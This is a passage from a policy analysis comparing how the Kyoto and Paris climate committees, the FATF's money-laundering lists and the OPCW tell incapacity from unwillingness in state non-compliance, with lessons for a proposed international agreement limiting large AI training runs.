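Negotiators can decide in advance how much a compliance body must know about cause before it finds a breach. If each party guarantees that no training run above the limit will take place on its territory (a duty of result), the hosted run becomes a breach as soon as the customer passes the limit. Except in rare cases of force majeure, the reason doesn't affect that finding, though it can still guide the response. The body could reach a finding quickly, but it would find the small state in breach just as it would the major power.

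If an agreement requires states to make proper efforts, the compliance body must consider a state's capacity when deciding whether it complied. This is fairer to small states, but the decision takes longer. The body may also conclude that a dangerous run took place and no state broke the agreement.

One treaty can contain both kinds of duty. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each party must submit a national plan every five years, which is a duty of result. It must then make its best efforts to achieve what the plan contains. The International Court of Justice notes that neither kind of duty is automatically more demanding.

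An AI agreement could use guarantees for what a government itself controls. Each state would guarantee that its own laboratories stay below the limit, that it keeps a register of large data centres, and that it replies within days when the compliance body identifies a suspicious customer. It would promise proper efforts to police everyone else. The small state might then be excused for not discovering the hosted run, but not for ignoring the compliance body's message identifying the customer.

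## How did the Kyoto Protocol divide cases between help and penalties?

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that set emission targets for industrialised countries, assigned help and penalties to separate branches of its Compliance Committee. The facilitative branch helped states to comply, and the enforcement branch penalised them. The committee chose the branch according to which rule a state had broken, and usually did not have to decide whether the state had been unable or unwilling to comply.

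### How the committee worked

The committee's rules appear in the *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention to which the protocol belongs. The parties adopted them in December 2005 as decision 27/CMP.1. Each branch had ten members: one from each of the five UN regions, one from the small island states, two from industrialised countries and two from other countries. Members served as individuals, and those in the enforcement branch needed legal experience.

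The teams of international experts who reviewed each industrialised country's reports could start a case by raising a problem. A state could also start one by reporting itself, or by reporting another state and supplying evidence. Under the UNFCCC's *Rules of procedure of the Compliance Committee of the Kyoto Protocol* (2022), the chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches then had seven days to decide which branch should take the case.

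Members tried to reach decisions by consensus. If they failed, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, so three members could block it when all ten voted. Decisions in the enforcement branch also needed a majority among members from industrialised countries and a majority among the other members.

| **Problem** | **Branch** | **Consequences** |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions above the target | Enforcement | A smaller allowance in the next period, a ban on selling allowances, and a plan to return to compliance |
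| Failure to meet reporting standards | Enforcement | A public declaration of non-compliance and a plan to fix the problem |
| Failure to meet the conditions for carbon trading | Enforcement | Suspension from the carbon markets until the state meets them |
| Risk of missing a target in future | Facilitative | Advice, recommendations, and help with finding money or technology |

Each country with a target had an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012, and could buy and sell parts of it. After the experts' final review, a country that had emitted too much had 100 days to buy enough allowances to cover the gap. This was a cure period, which gives a state time to correct a violation before it faces consequences. If the country was still 10 million tonnes over its allowance at the end, it would lose 13 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period. The extra 30 per cent worked like interest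 on a loan, and made delaying emissions cuts less attractive.

### Where the rules considered cause

Article 18 of the protocol required the parties to take account of the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of non-compliance when they designed the committee's procedures. The procedures repeat this phrase only once, in the paragraph on reporting failures. Even there, the enforcement branch had to declare the state non-compliant and demand a plan, whatever the cause. The paragraphs on missed targets and trading rights did not allow the enforcement branch to vary the penalty by cause.

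Cause came up again only after the enforcement branch had found a violation, when the state had to submit a plan, normally within three months, that included an analysis of the causes. The first analysis therefore came from the violator, too late to affect the finding. The facilitative branch had more freedom, because it had to consider each state's capabilities and circumstances.

The negotiators had taken some account of capacity in advance. Developing countries had no emission targets, and the enforcement branch had no power over them. The committee also had to respect any flexibility the parties had granted to former communist countries moving to a market economy. But these broad groups made no allowance for an industrialised country with a weak climate office.

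In some cases, it made sense to ignore why a country had failed to comply. The UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism* lists supporting the credibility of the carbon market among the mechanism's purposes. A country that buys allowances needs to trust the seller's emissions figures, and false figures are the same problem for the buyer whether the ministry that produced them was understaffed or dishonest. Suspending the seller was a protective measure, meaning that it contained the danger without waiting for a finding about blame.

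An AI agreement could similarly bar a country that cannot account for its large clusters of chips from importing more chips until it can. A compliance body could apply this rule after either the hosted run or the secret run without deciding what the government had intended. But the small state might still need help to meet the condition, and Kyoto's enforcement branch had none to offer.

### How the enforcement branch treated weak administrations

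The enforcement branch's first case, against Greece, concerned administrative capacity. Every industrialised country had to run a national system for measuring its emissions, with clear responsibilities and competent staff. During 2007 the Greek environment ministry took over the technical work from a contractor, and by early 2008 it had given part of that work to another contractor. According to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008), the reviewers lacked information about whether the first contractor had passed on its knowledge and could not meet the new staff. Greece had also submitted its 2005 emissions inventory more than seven months late.

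The branch took advice from four experts on what level of competence the staff needed and whether Greek administrative law was part of the problem. It examined Greece's capacity closely in order to establish the violation, since the rule itself required adequate capacity. In April 2008 the branch declared Greece non-compliant by eight votes to one and suspended it from the carbon markets.

Greece had just delivered its next inventory on time. The branch replied that one punctual report did not prove that the system could keep working through another change of contractor. In October the branch sent back Greece's first plan for containing too little information, so Greece was still suspended nearly six months after the decision.

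Seven more states had cases before the branch by the end of 2012.

| **State** | **Problem** | **Progress of the case** |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | National system | Suspension in April 2008, with the first plan sent back in October |
| Canada | Registry of allowances | Closed in June 2008, two months after the case arrived |
| Croatia | Size of its allowance | Preliminary finding in October 2009, with an appeal withdrawn in August 2011 |
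| Bulgaria | National system | Opened in 2009–10 and continued in 2010–11 |
| Romania | National system | Final decision in August 2011, trading rights restored in July 2012 |
| Ukraine | National system | Final decision in October 2011, trading rights restored in March 2012 |
| Lithuania | National system | Opened in 2011 and continued in 2011–12 |
| Slovakia | Reporting, including a dispute over its emissions figures | Opened in 2011–12 |

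Five of the eight cases concerned national systems, and Canada's concerned the registry that tracked its allowances. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* for 2012 adds a disagreement about whether to adjust Slovakia's figures. None of the eight could have been about a missed target, because the first target period did not end until December 2012. The UNFCCC also lists later cases on Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein, and a second one on Ukraine.

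In the cases with clear dates, countries took less than a year to fix their compliance problems. Romania regained its trading rights after ten and a half months, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol*. Ukraine regained its rights after just under five months, according to the same database.

Romania and Ukraine repaired their systems under suspension, without help from the facilitative branch, which is evidence against the view that only help can cure incapacity. Both had allowances to spare because their emissions had fallen steeply since 1990, so suspension stopped them from selling something valuable. They may have wanted to meet the standard anyway, and improving an emissions inventory is a manageable task for a country of their size. They were more like a small state that could afford inspectors but had other priorities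 than like one that could not hire inspectors at any price.

Croatia's violation resulted from a dispute over an unclear rule, the kind Chayes and Chayes would expect, rather than from incapacity or concealment. Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, from which it calculated its allowance, and the expert reviewers did not accept the addition. In a submission on the UNFCCC website, Croatia argued that the convention's parties had approved the addition and that five other former communist countries had received flexibility on the same grounds. The enforcement branch disagreed. Croatia appealed but withdrew the appeal in August 2011, as the environmental news service IISD (2011) reported. Neither technical help nor a test of Croatia's honesty would have resolved the dispute.

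The enforcement branch could refer a case to the facilitative branch at any time, and some states asked it to, including Ukraine in July 2016, during its second case. According to the UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017), the enforcement branch always refused because it considered referral inappropriate while a state had unresolved problems under mandatory rules. Almost everything it handled involved mandatory rules, so in practice a state could qualify for referral only after it had fixed the problem, when it no longer needed much help.

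The refusal protected the carbon market, because the facilitative branch could not suspend any state. But under Kyoto's structure a state could receive either help or suspension, and many states needed both. A compliance body for AI could avoid this problem by stopping chip imports to the small state and sending it inspectors at the same time.

### A branch with hardly any cases

The facilitative branch had very little to do. By mid-2017, after eleven years, no state had reported itself to the committee, and the facilitative branch had received no cases from the enforcement branch or from the expert reviewers' formal questions.

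A state had little to gain by reporting itself. It would have to admit a failure to other governments, and the facilitative branch could offer advice and help with finding money but had none of its own. The ozone regime, by contrast, has an assistance fund. Self-referral may work better where it gives the state access to something it needs.

Only one complaint by states against other states reached the facilitative branch. In May 2006 South Africa, on behalf of a large group of developing countries, complained that 15 countries were late with their national reports. The 15 included Germany, France, Canada and Russia, so a general lack of money was unlikely to explain every delay. The branch dropped the cases against Latvia and Slovenia, which had submitted their reports in the meantime. For the other 13, it could not get three-quarters of the votes either to proceed or not to proceed, so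 it never considered why the reports were late.

For several years the branch was also unsure of its powers. Luxembourg had still not submitted the same report in October 2008, nearly three years after the deadline. In 2007 and 2009 the committee asked the protocol's parties what it could do about such delays. The parties told the late countries to hurry but did not answer the committee's question, so in 2010 the branch began to develop its own practice.

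The facilitative branch started by writing to Monaco, whose report was late. The branch's chair offered assistance on 28 July 2010, and in September Monaco promised the report by early November. Monaco missed that date, the chair wrote again, and the report arrived in March 2011. Monaco's following report was also late. In 2014, Monaco replied to another letter, explaining the delay and saying it did not need support.

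An exchange of letters may have been a reasonable response to a late report. It also produced some useful evidence, because a state that turns down help can hardly blame a lack of it later. But asking a government whether it needs help is much less thorough than investigating what it can do.

The branch could also give early warning to countries that seemed likely to miss their emission targets. In 2012 it considered Italy, Austria and Croatia, but decided that the reviewers' reports contained too little information to act on. Two years later it concluded that all three were on track. By mid-2017 it had approached only Monaco and Canada.

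### Canada's two cases

Canada had cases before both branches, four years apart. The first was about its national registry, the electronic system for recording its holdings and transfers of allowances. Canada had not set one up when the reviewers visited. It admitted the delay and attributed it to procurement, which it had started only in July 2007, after announcing a new domestic climate plan.

By the hearing on 14 June 2008, Canada had a registry, and an independent assessment published two days earlier had found it good enough. The enforcement branch closed the case the day after the hearing. Procurement might have been slow because of mild incapacity or because the government had given the registry a low priority. The branch did not have to decide which, because Canada had solved the problem.

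The branch did record that Canada had been non-compliant when the reviewers published their report in April. Canada asked the branch to delete that sentence, arguing that the rules allowed it to decide whether a state "is" in compliance, but not whether it "was". This principle would be dangerous in an AI agreement, because a state could keep the model from a forbidden training run and avoid any finding by ending the run before the hearing.

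The second case concerned Canada's emissions target. The facilitative branch noted a possible problem with the target in 2011, and by February 2012 the expert reviewers had expressed strong concern. Canada had by then given notice that it would leave the protocol in December 2012. The chair of the branch wrote to Canada on 9 February to offer a dialogue. Canada replied on 5 April that it saw little value in one because it was withdrawing, and the branch closed the matter in October.

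Canada had already decided to leave the Protocol, so advice was of little use. The penalty was not much of a threat either. The enforcement branch could not judge whether Canada had met its target until reviewers had checked its 2012 emissions, and by then Canada would have left. Canada would also have no allowance for the next period, so the branch would have nothing to deduct from.

Leaving was legal, so the reply does not prove that Canada deliberately violated the protocol, but it is much better evidence of what the government wanted than the registry delay was. In 2008 Canada built the registry the rules required once the committee took up the matter, while in 2012 it declined even to discuss how it might comply. A major power planning a secret training run might also prefer to withdraw openly if the agreement let it leave before any penalty took effect.

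### Help without penalties under the Paris Agreement

The Kyoto committee resolved its last enforcement case in September 2025 and has no further meetings planned, according to UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025). The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a separate twelve-member committee that cannot penalise anyone. In the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), the committee describes its role as "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

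The Paris committee can open a case without a referral from any state when a state fails to submit a national climate plan or a mandatory report, but it needs the state's consent to examine serious and persistent flaws in the reports it does submit. The rules also allow for limited capacity in advance by letting the least developed countries and small island states decide when to submit some of the reports.

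In April 2025 the committee found that 171 of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties had not submitted the climate plan due that February. Another 37 cases concerned missing reports, for a total of 208, according to UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee wrote to ask the governments what was delaying them. By October, 63 had replied about their plans and seven about their reports.

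Governments mentioned shortages of staff, money and data, as well as changes of government and armed conflict. Four of them discussed their difficulties directly with the committee, which had not held such consultations before. The committee has since completed a guide to the support available.

The replies contain many claims of incapacity, but the committee published the reasons as an anonymised list, so outsiders cannot check any particular country's explanation. Because no penalty depends on the answers, governments have less reason to invent excuses and the committee has less reason to test them. A compliance body that could impose penalties would have to be more sceptical of such claims.

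By July 2026, 45 parties still had no new plan and 14 had not submitted all their mandatory reports. The climate policy organisation C2ES credits the committee with a significant increase in compliance in *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026). The committee's letters may well have helped, but many governments were probably late rather than unwilling and would have finished their plans anyway. Of the new plans, 75 arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, which included the annual UN climate summit.

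The UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026) also notes that 12 parties with missing plans or reports had never answered the committee, despite several reminders. A government might leave such letters unanswered because its ministry has no climate staff or because it does not care about them. The committee planned to invite all 12 parties to its September meeting. According to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026), the committee's members could not agree on whether to name the parties publicly.

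## How does the anti-money-laundering regime separate slow reformers from uncooperative states?

Three times a year, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has to judge whether late governments are trying to comply, which the climate committees seldom had to do. The FATF sets international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. When a country's controls are weak, the FATF agrees a list of dated tasks with its government, asks for a political promise to complete them, and then monitors its progress. Countries that keep working stay on what outsiders call the grey list, while those that refuse to promise, or promise and then stall, can be put on the black list.

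The FATF has 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its standards across most of the rest of the world. The standards are recommendations rather than a treaty, so a country on either list has not necessarily broken international law. But the FATF still has to decide how to treat countries that fall short, and it publishes those decisions in its lists.

### From evaluation to the grey list

The process begins with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries assess whether the country has the right laws and institutions and whether they work. To judge how well they work, the experts rate the country against eleven outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers.

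This account follows the October 2024 version of the FATF's procedures (FATF, 2024), which the FATF amended again in June 2026. A country with poor ratings goes to a review group. It qualifies, for example, if it scores badly on 15 or more of the recommendations, or if its effectiveness is low on six or more of the eleven outcomes, so a country with good laws that nobody applies can still qualify.

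The country then usually has a twelve-month observation period to fix the problems before any public listing. According to an FATF guide, other members and the regional bodies support the country during this year. At the end, a regional group of experts checks the results. If important tasks remain, the group draws up an action plan with deadlines, in consultation with the country, and the FATF asks for a "high-level political commitment" to carry it out. The country goes on the grey list once it has made that commitment and the FATF's members have adopted the plan.

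A country thus goes on the grey list when it commits to the reforms needed to get off it. Kyoto's enforcement branch, by contrast, imposed suspensions whether or not the state agreed to do anything.

Four listings in the FATF's June 2026 grey list show the usual pace (FATF, 2026). Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina made their commitments 17 to 20 months after the adoption of their evaluations. By then, Kuwait had made significant progress on "the vast majority" of the recommended actions and had only three tasks left. The FATF listed it anyway, so a place on the grey list is weak evidence that a government is unwilling to reform.

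The FATF meets three times a year, and a listed country normally reports its progress to the regional experts at every second meeting. If it misses the deadlines for most of its tasks, it must report at every one. A country with no immediate deadline can skip a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026, and nobody treats this as a refusal to cooperate. The Paris committee has a harder time interpreting the silence of the 12 parties that never answered its letters, because those parties had not agreed to a schedule of replies.

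Once the country finishes its plan, at least five people from the regional group visit for about two days. They check that the reforms are in place and that a minister, or someone of similar rank, still supports them. The country then comes off the list only if all the members agree.

### What triggers escalation

About a year after a country makes its political commitment, the FATF begins to judge its overall progress. Under the 2024 procedures, the FATF may find progress insufficient if most of the tasks "have not been fully or largely addressed within the agreed timelines". It may also do so if the country does not cooperate adequately with the review, or if there are "other indications that the high-level political commitment no longer applies".

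If the FATF finds that the country has made too little progress, or the country never made the commitment, it issues a separate public statement. The statement puts the country on the black list and calls on members to have their banks check customers and transactions linked to it more closely, which is known as enhanced due diligence. If the country still does not commit or finish its plan, the FATF may call for countermeasures, such as a ban on new branches of that country's banks.

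Only the second ground directly concerns a government's willingness to reform. A government that wanted to reform but had too few investigators could miss most of its deadlines and so meet the first ground. The procedures do not require the FATF to establish why the tasks remain undone. But they provide only that it "may" find insufficient progress, which leaves room to excuse a country that is clearly trying.

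A country is unlikely to reach the FATF's black list for slow progress within two years of its evaluation, because it has a year of observation and then about another year before the first overall judgement. The thirty-day computation in the hosted run would be over long before then. Proposals to certify countries' AI oversight on the FATF's model would therefore need a faster procedure for stopping a dangerous run, though two years is a reasonable time to see whether a small state is building an inspectorate.

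### Eight countries and their promises

Recent cases show how much the outcome depends on what a country does after it promises.

| **Country** | **Plan or commitment** | **Progress** | **Position after the October 2026 meeting** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | Completed | Off the grey list after two years |
| Monaco | June 2024 | Completed | Off after two years and four months |
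| Bulgaria | October 2023 | Completed | Off after three years |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | Completed | Off after four years |
| Vietnam | June 2023 | Some tasks still untouched after two years | Grey list, with a warning |
| Haiti | June 2021 | All deadlines expired, but work continuing | Grey list |
| Myanmar | February 2020 | Most tasks undone a year after the deadline | Black list since October 2022, with extra checks |
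| Iran | 2016 | Most of the plan unaddressed | Black list, with countermeasures since February 2020 |

The first four left the list together on 30 October 2026. Their tasks differed, so the times they took are only roughly comparable, but wealth clearly did not decide the pace. Côte d'Ivoire took less time than Monaco or Bulgaria. Monaco, one of the richest places in the world, had to add staff to its financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious transactions, and judges and prosecutors to its courts. Congo also had to find adequate resources for its financial intelligence unit. The FATF treated the shortage of staff in both countries as a task for the government to complete, and both governments did so.

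Haiti and Myanmar are the most useful pair for a compliance body to compare, because both missed their deadlines. By June 2026, five years after Haiti made its commitment, its last deadline had expired and six areas of work remained. The FATF nevertheless recognised the government's political commitment and its efforts "in the midst of the challenging social, economic and security situation", and encouraged Haiti to continue. It treated Cameroon, whose deadlines had also expired, similarly, but without mentioning a national crisis.

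Myanmar's plan expired in September 2021. In October 2022 the FATF concluded that progress had stalled and moved the country to the black list, where it remains. Myanmar and Haiti face the same formal test, so the FATF must have read their conduct differently. Haiti kept producing results, however slowly, and its leaders kept saying they would finish.

Myanmar's listing does not prove that its government could have done better. The army seized power in February 2021, partway through the country's reform plan, and the coup probably affected both the authorities' ability to reform and their willingness. The FATF did not have to separate the two. It asked for extra checks on business with Myanmar but not for countermeasures, and it told countries not to disrupt humanitarian aid or legitimate trade.

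### Vietnam's slow start

Vietnam is a harder case because it has a functioning state and has done some of the work. The FATF put it on the grey list in June 2023. That October, a deputy prime minister called for "drastic measures" to get off the list within two years, according to VietnamPlus' *Drastic measures needed to remove Vietnam from money laundering grey list*. Nguyen's *Vietnam strives to be removed from money laundering grey list* reported that the plan contained 17 actions over the same two years.

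By December 2024, with three-quarters of that time gone, Vietnam had made no progress on 16 of the 17 actions and had only partly completed the other. These figures come from Vietnam's banking association (VNBA, 2025), and there is little reason to suspect exaggeration because they are unflattering. By October 2025, only five actions still showed no progress.

If eleven actions could start moving within ten months, a shortage of staff probably does not explain why almost nothing happened in the previous eighteen. The government may have given the work a low priority. But new laws take time to prepare, and several could have reached visible progress together. The banking association also mentions limited resources. To choose between these explanations, the FATF would need evidence that dated progress reports rarely contain, such as when ministries asked for staff and who refused the requests.

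Vietnam took further steps in 2026. A deputy prime minister signed a new national plan on 26 June (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent*, 2026), and parliament extended the anti-money-laundering law to crypto assets (Viet Nam News, *Crypto assets added to anti-money laundering law*, 2026). In October, the FATF still put Vietnam "on notice for dragging its feet on reform" (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

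A commentary published by Việt Tân, a Vietnamese opposition group, argues that the real question is why the authorities have not fully enforced the measures that could make wealth more transparent, rather than how much more time Vietnam needs. Its title suggests an answer by asking who is afraid of transparency. The group has an obvious interest in that answer, but the question is worth asking of any government that has the necessary powers and does not use them.

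The warning lets the FATF act before it knows why Vietnam is behind. If Vietnam's officials are short of time, they lose nothing yet, and if they have been putting the work off, they now have a reason to stop. Vietnam's actions after the warning will be better evidence of its intentions than its statements so far.

### Iran and North Korea

The October statement kept Iran and North Korea under countermeasures, according to a US Treasury notice to American banks that appears in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Iran's treatment is based on ten years of conduct. According to Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns*, the FATF found that Iran had still not addressed most of the plan it agreed in 2016. Iran had also joined the relevant conventions with reservations that the FATF considers inconsistent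 with its standards. A reservation is a deliberate legal act, so it is much stronger evidence of intent than a missed deadline.

Iran's government is divided. President Masoud Pezeshkian wants more cooperation with the FATF because the restrictions hurt the economy, while hardliners oppose concessions. The FATF acknowledged Iran's "re-engagement" and limited progress on freezing assets, but kept the countermeasures. It judges a state by what the state as a whole has completed, so a government cannot escape countermeasures by pointing to a sympathetic minister. The drawback is that reformers have little to show for their efforts until the plan is nearly complete.

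### Sparing the weakest countries

Until recently, the FATF dealt with incapacity mostly by being patient after it had listed a country. In October 2024 it also changed which countries it would list in the first place. The FATF (2024) announced that a country with poor ratings would now have priority for review only if it met at least one of these conditions:

- it is a member of the FATF
- the World Bank classes it as a high-income country, and it has more than two banks
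- its financial sector exceeds $10 billion, measured by broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in its economy.

More lenient rules apply to the least developed countries, a United Nations category for the poorest states. Even those above the $10 billion threshold usually avoid review unless they pose a significant risk, and those that enter review can have two years of observation instead of one. The FATF expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round of evaluations.

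The FATF's two accounts of this protection differ. According to the announcement, a least developed country avoids priority review unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. Under the October 2024 procedures, the country avoids review only if the review group reaches a consensus that it does not pose a significant risk. If members disagree, the country would be protected only under the announcement's version. Anyone drafting a similar exemption for AI would have to decide whether consensus is needed to review a country or to exempt it.

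These criteria do not excuse any country from the standards. A country below the threshold goes into a pool, but its regional body keeps monitoring its progress, and the FATF can start a full review at any time. This reduces the risk, which worried the seabed judges, that businesses would move to states with lighter duties, because a small country that began to attract large amounts of dirty money could lose its protection.

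The $10 billion line measures how much harm weak controls could do to other countries, and only indirectly what a government can afford. For AI, the number of advanced chips in a country would be a closer equivalent. The small state in the hosted run might fall below any threshold based on national income, although its 2,000 chips are enough to break the training limit. One new data centre could also change its position much faster than a banking sector grows, so an annual review of the figures might come too late.

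### What a listing costs

The grey list carries no official penalty, though investors may still react to it. The FATF does not ask for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, and it warns banks against "derisking", or cutting off whole classes of customers to avoid risk.

Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the size of that reaction in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They used data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and a machine-learning method chose which other influences on investment to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

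This effect is very large and should be treated with some caution. The failings that lead the FATF to list a country, such as corruption or weak courts, may also drive investors away, and the controls remove only the influences that the data capture. The average is also a poor guide to any particular country, since some have far more foreign investment to lose than others.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries, and that exposure to international markets strengthened the effect. Morse argues that banks and investors use the list to judge risk, and so enforce the standards without a government order.

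If that is right, the FATF has less control over its distinction than its procedures suggest. It can describe Haiti as committed and warn Vietnam about its pace, but a bank that only checks whether a country is on the list will treat both alike. The pressure is also weakest on states already under heavy sanctions, where a compliance body might need it most, because they have little foreign investment left to lose. An AI agreement could not rely on banks in the same way, although chip makers and cloud companies might react to a similar list if selling to a listed country brought legal risks.

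### Objections

Critics say that the lists punish poor countries for being poor. The capital flow estimates partly support this complaint, since a government that loses investment has less money for investigators. The FATF replies that dirty money hurts the poorest countries most, by draining funds from health and education, and that it wants banks to protect remittances and humanitarian payments. It conceded part of the argument in its 2024 criteria. Some governments have also softened the consequences of being listed. According to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), since 30 June British firms have had to apply enhanced checks automatically only to black-listed countries, though they must still consider other evidence of risk.

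Another complaint is that politics decides who goes on the lists. None of the 22 places on the June 2026 grey list was a member of the G20 group of large economies. Large economies are not fully protected, since Türkiye and South Africa, both G20 members, spent years on the list earlier, and the 2024 criteria give FATF members priority for review whatever their income. But the procedures leave room for politics, because any delegation can nominate a country for review, and a country's status stays the same unless members reach a consensus to change it. Allies of a country on the grey list could keep it off the black list, and rivals could delay its exit. A major power under an AI agreement would probably have more allies to protect it in this way than Haiti does.

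The third worry is that governments pass laws to satisfy the FATF and then ignore them. This worry applies to Morse's results, because a new criminal law is easy to count but may never lead to a prosecution. The FATF addresses the problem by rating effectiveness separately, and many of the tasks it sets require results. Kenya, for example, has to increase its investigations and prosecutions of money laundering, and Bolivia has to punish companies that hide their real owners.

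Such tasks are harder to fake than a law, but a government can still open weak cases to improve its numbers, and inspectors on a two-day visit have little time to notice. In the hosted run, a register of cloud customers would show only that the small state had bought the software. Records of rentals that its officials had questioned, and of accounts that providers had closed as a result, would be better evidence that the officials were using the register.

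## How have weapons inspectors told missing laws from concealed programmes?

The FATF infers a government's will mainly from the deadlines it meets or misses. Weapons inspectors can also compare what a government declares with what they find on its territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and requires its 193 parties to pass laws against them. A state can break the treaty through neglect or through concealment. The OPCW sends lawyers to help states that lack the required laws, whereas Syria lost its vote after it hid and used chemical weapons.

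### Missing laws

Article VII of the convention requires each party to adopt "appropriate penal legislation" and to tell the OPCW what it has done, according to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*. Without such a law, police who caught a private group making the nerve agent sarin might have no suitable offence to charge it with. Dunworth's *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (2019) describes a division of labour between national agencies and the international body.

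Many parties were slow to legislate. In October 2003, more than six years after the convention took effect, the parties agreed on an action plan to speed up legislation. Only about a third of them then reported having laws that covered all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025). The parties changed the criteria in 2013, so that share is only roughly comparable with the later counts in OPCW (2021) and the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

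| **National laws** | **2021** | **July 2025** |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all the basic measures | 118 states | 130 states |
| Cover some of them | 40 states | 36 states |
| None, or none reported | 35 states | 27 states |

Six of the seven basic measures concern a state's law, which must define the treaty's terms, control toxic chemicals and the trade in them, ban the forbidden activities, set penalties, cover offences committed abroad, and allow the government to issue detailed regulations. The seventh is a national office that deals with the OPCW. All but one of the parties have this office, probably because a government can often create one without waiting for parliament.

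The bottom row of the table combines states that have no law with states that have not told the OPCW about one. When the OPCW asked every party for an update in March 2025, only 9 of these 27 states replied, compared with 127 of the other 166. A few governments said they struggled to report because they had too few staff, high turnover and poor records. When some states described weaker laws than they had reported in earlier years, OPCW staff contacted them, and some corrected their answers.

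Contradictory declarations can also be a sign of concealment, as they were in Syria. Inspectors told concealment from lost records by how the government responded to follow-up questions, since a ministry that has lost its files has little reason to resist questions about them.

The treaty requires the OPCW's staff to provide technical assistance, a duty quoted in the OPCW's *National Implementation Measures (Article VII)* (2015). They publish model provisions, review draft laws on request, and bring together governments that are stuck at the same stage. They also pair experienced national offices with weaker ones, and in 2024–25 they discussed five new pairings. For one country, they arranged a visit for four influential decision-makers and advised its delegation on how to argue for a bill. That country already had a draft, so it lacked political attention. Such help addresses a government's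 willingness to act as well as its ability.

Dunworth gives a good reason for starting with legal assistance. Most parties to weapons treaties have never had the weapons and pose no security risk. They may have joined to look responsible or to protect their trade, and the required laws have become complicated and expensive to prepare. Helping with those laws strengthens the treaty without overburdening these states.

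Patience has not worked everywhere, though. Twenty-two years after the action plan, 63 states still lacked complete laws, and a shortage of lawyers is unlikely to explain every case. The OPCW can leave the reasons unexamined because a missing law does little immediate harm in a country with no chemical industry. Its count covers only whether the laws exist, whereas the FATF also rates whether a country's laws work in practice.

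### Syria under Assad

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, during its civil war. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad's government acted under Western pressure after poison gas attacks on the opposition. Syria declared 27 production facilities, and the OPCW later verified that all of them had been destroyed. Syria also shipped its declared chemicals abroad in 2014, where other countries destroyed them.

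Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors have raised 26 issues about it since 2014 and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Syria declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others. The war could have caused some of these gaps innocently, for example by destroying records or leaving sites in rebel territory. Lack of money was a poor explanation, because foreign governments had contributed more than €48 million for destroying the weapons in 2013 and 2014.

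Chemical attacks provided stronger evidence of intent. An attack in Syria did not automatically implicate the government, since chlorine is a common industrial chemical and the OPCW believes that the militant group Islamic State also used chemical weapons. In 2018 the convention's parties therefore created a team to identify the attackers. Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of the attacks and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital.

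A shortage of ministry staff cannot explain an air force dropping sarin, which takes a supply of the agent, suitable bombs, trained crews and orders. The finding also contradicted Syria's declaration, because Syria could only have used sarin in 2017 if it had kept some back or made more. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* notes that Syria and its ally Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons.

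In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member governments, gave Syria 90 days to do three things:

- declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah
- declare all the chemical weapons and related facilities it still had
- resolve the remaining issues about its original declaration.

The 90 days gave the government time to correct its breach, but also tested its willingness to do so. Syria completed none of the three tasks. An honest but disorganised government might have needed much longer for the third. But the first required information that Syria's commanders must have had if the investigators were right, and that foreign experts could not have supplied.

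In April 2021 the OPCW's member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation's governing bodies. Syria remained a party and kept all its duties. Newsday reports that no member had faced this penalty before, so the OPCW had never used it against a state for missing laws.

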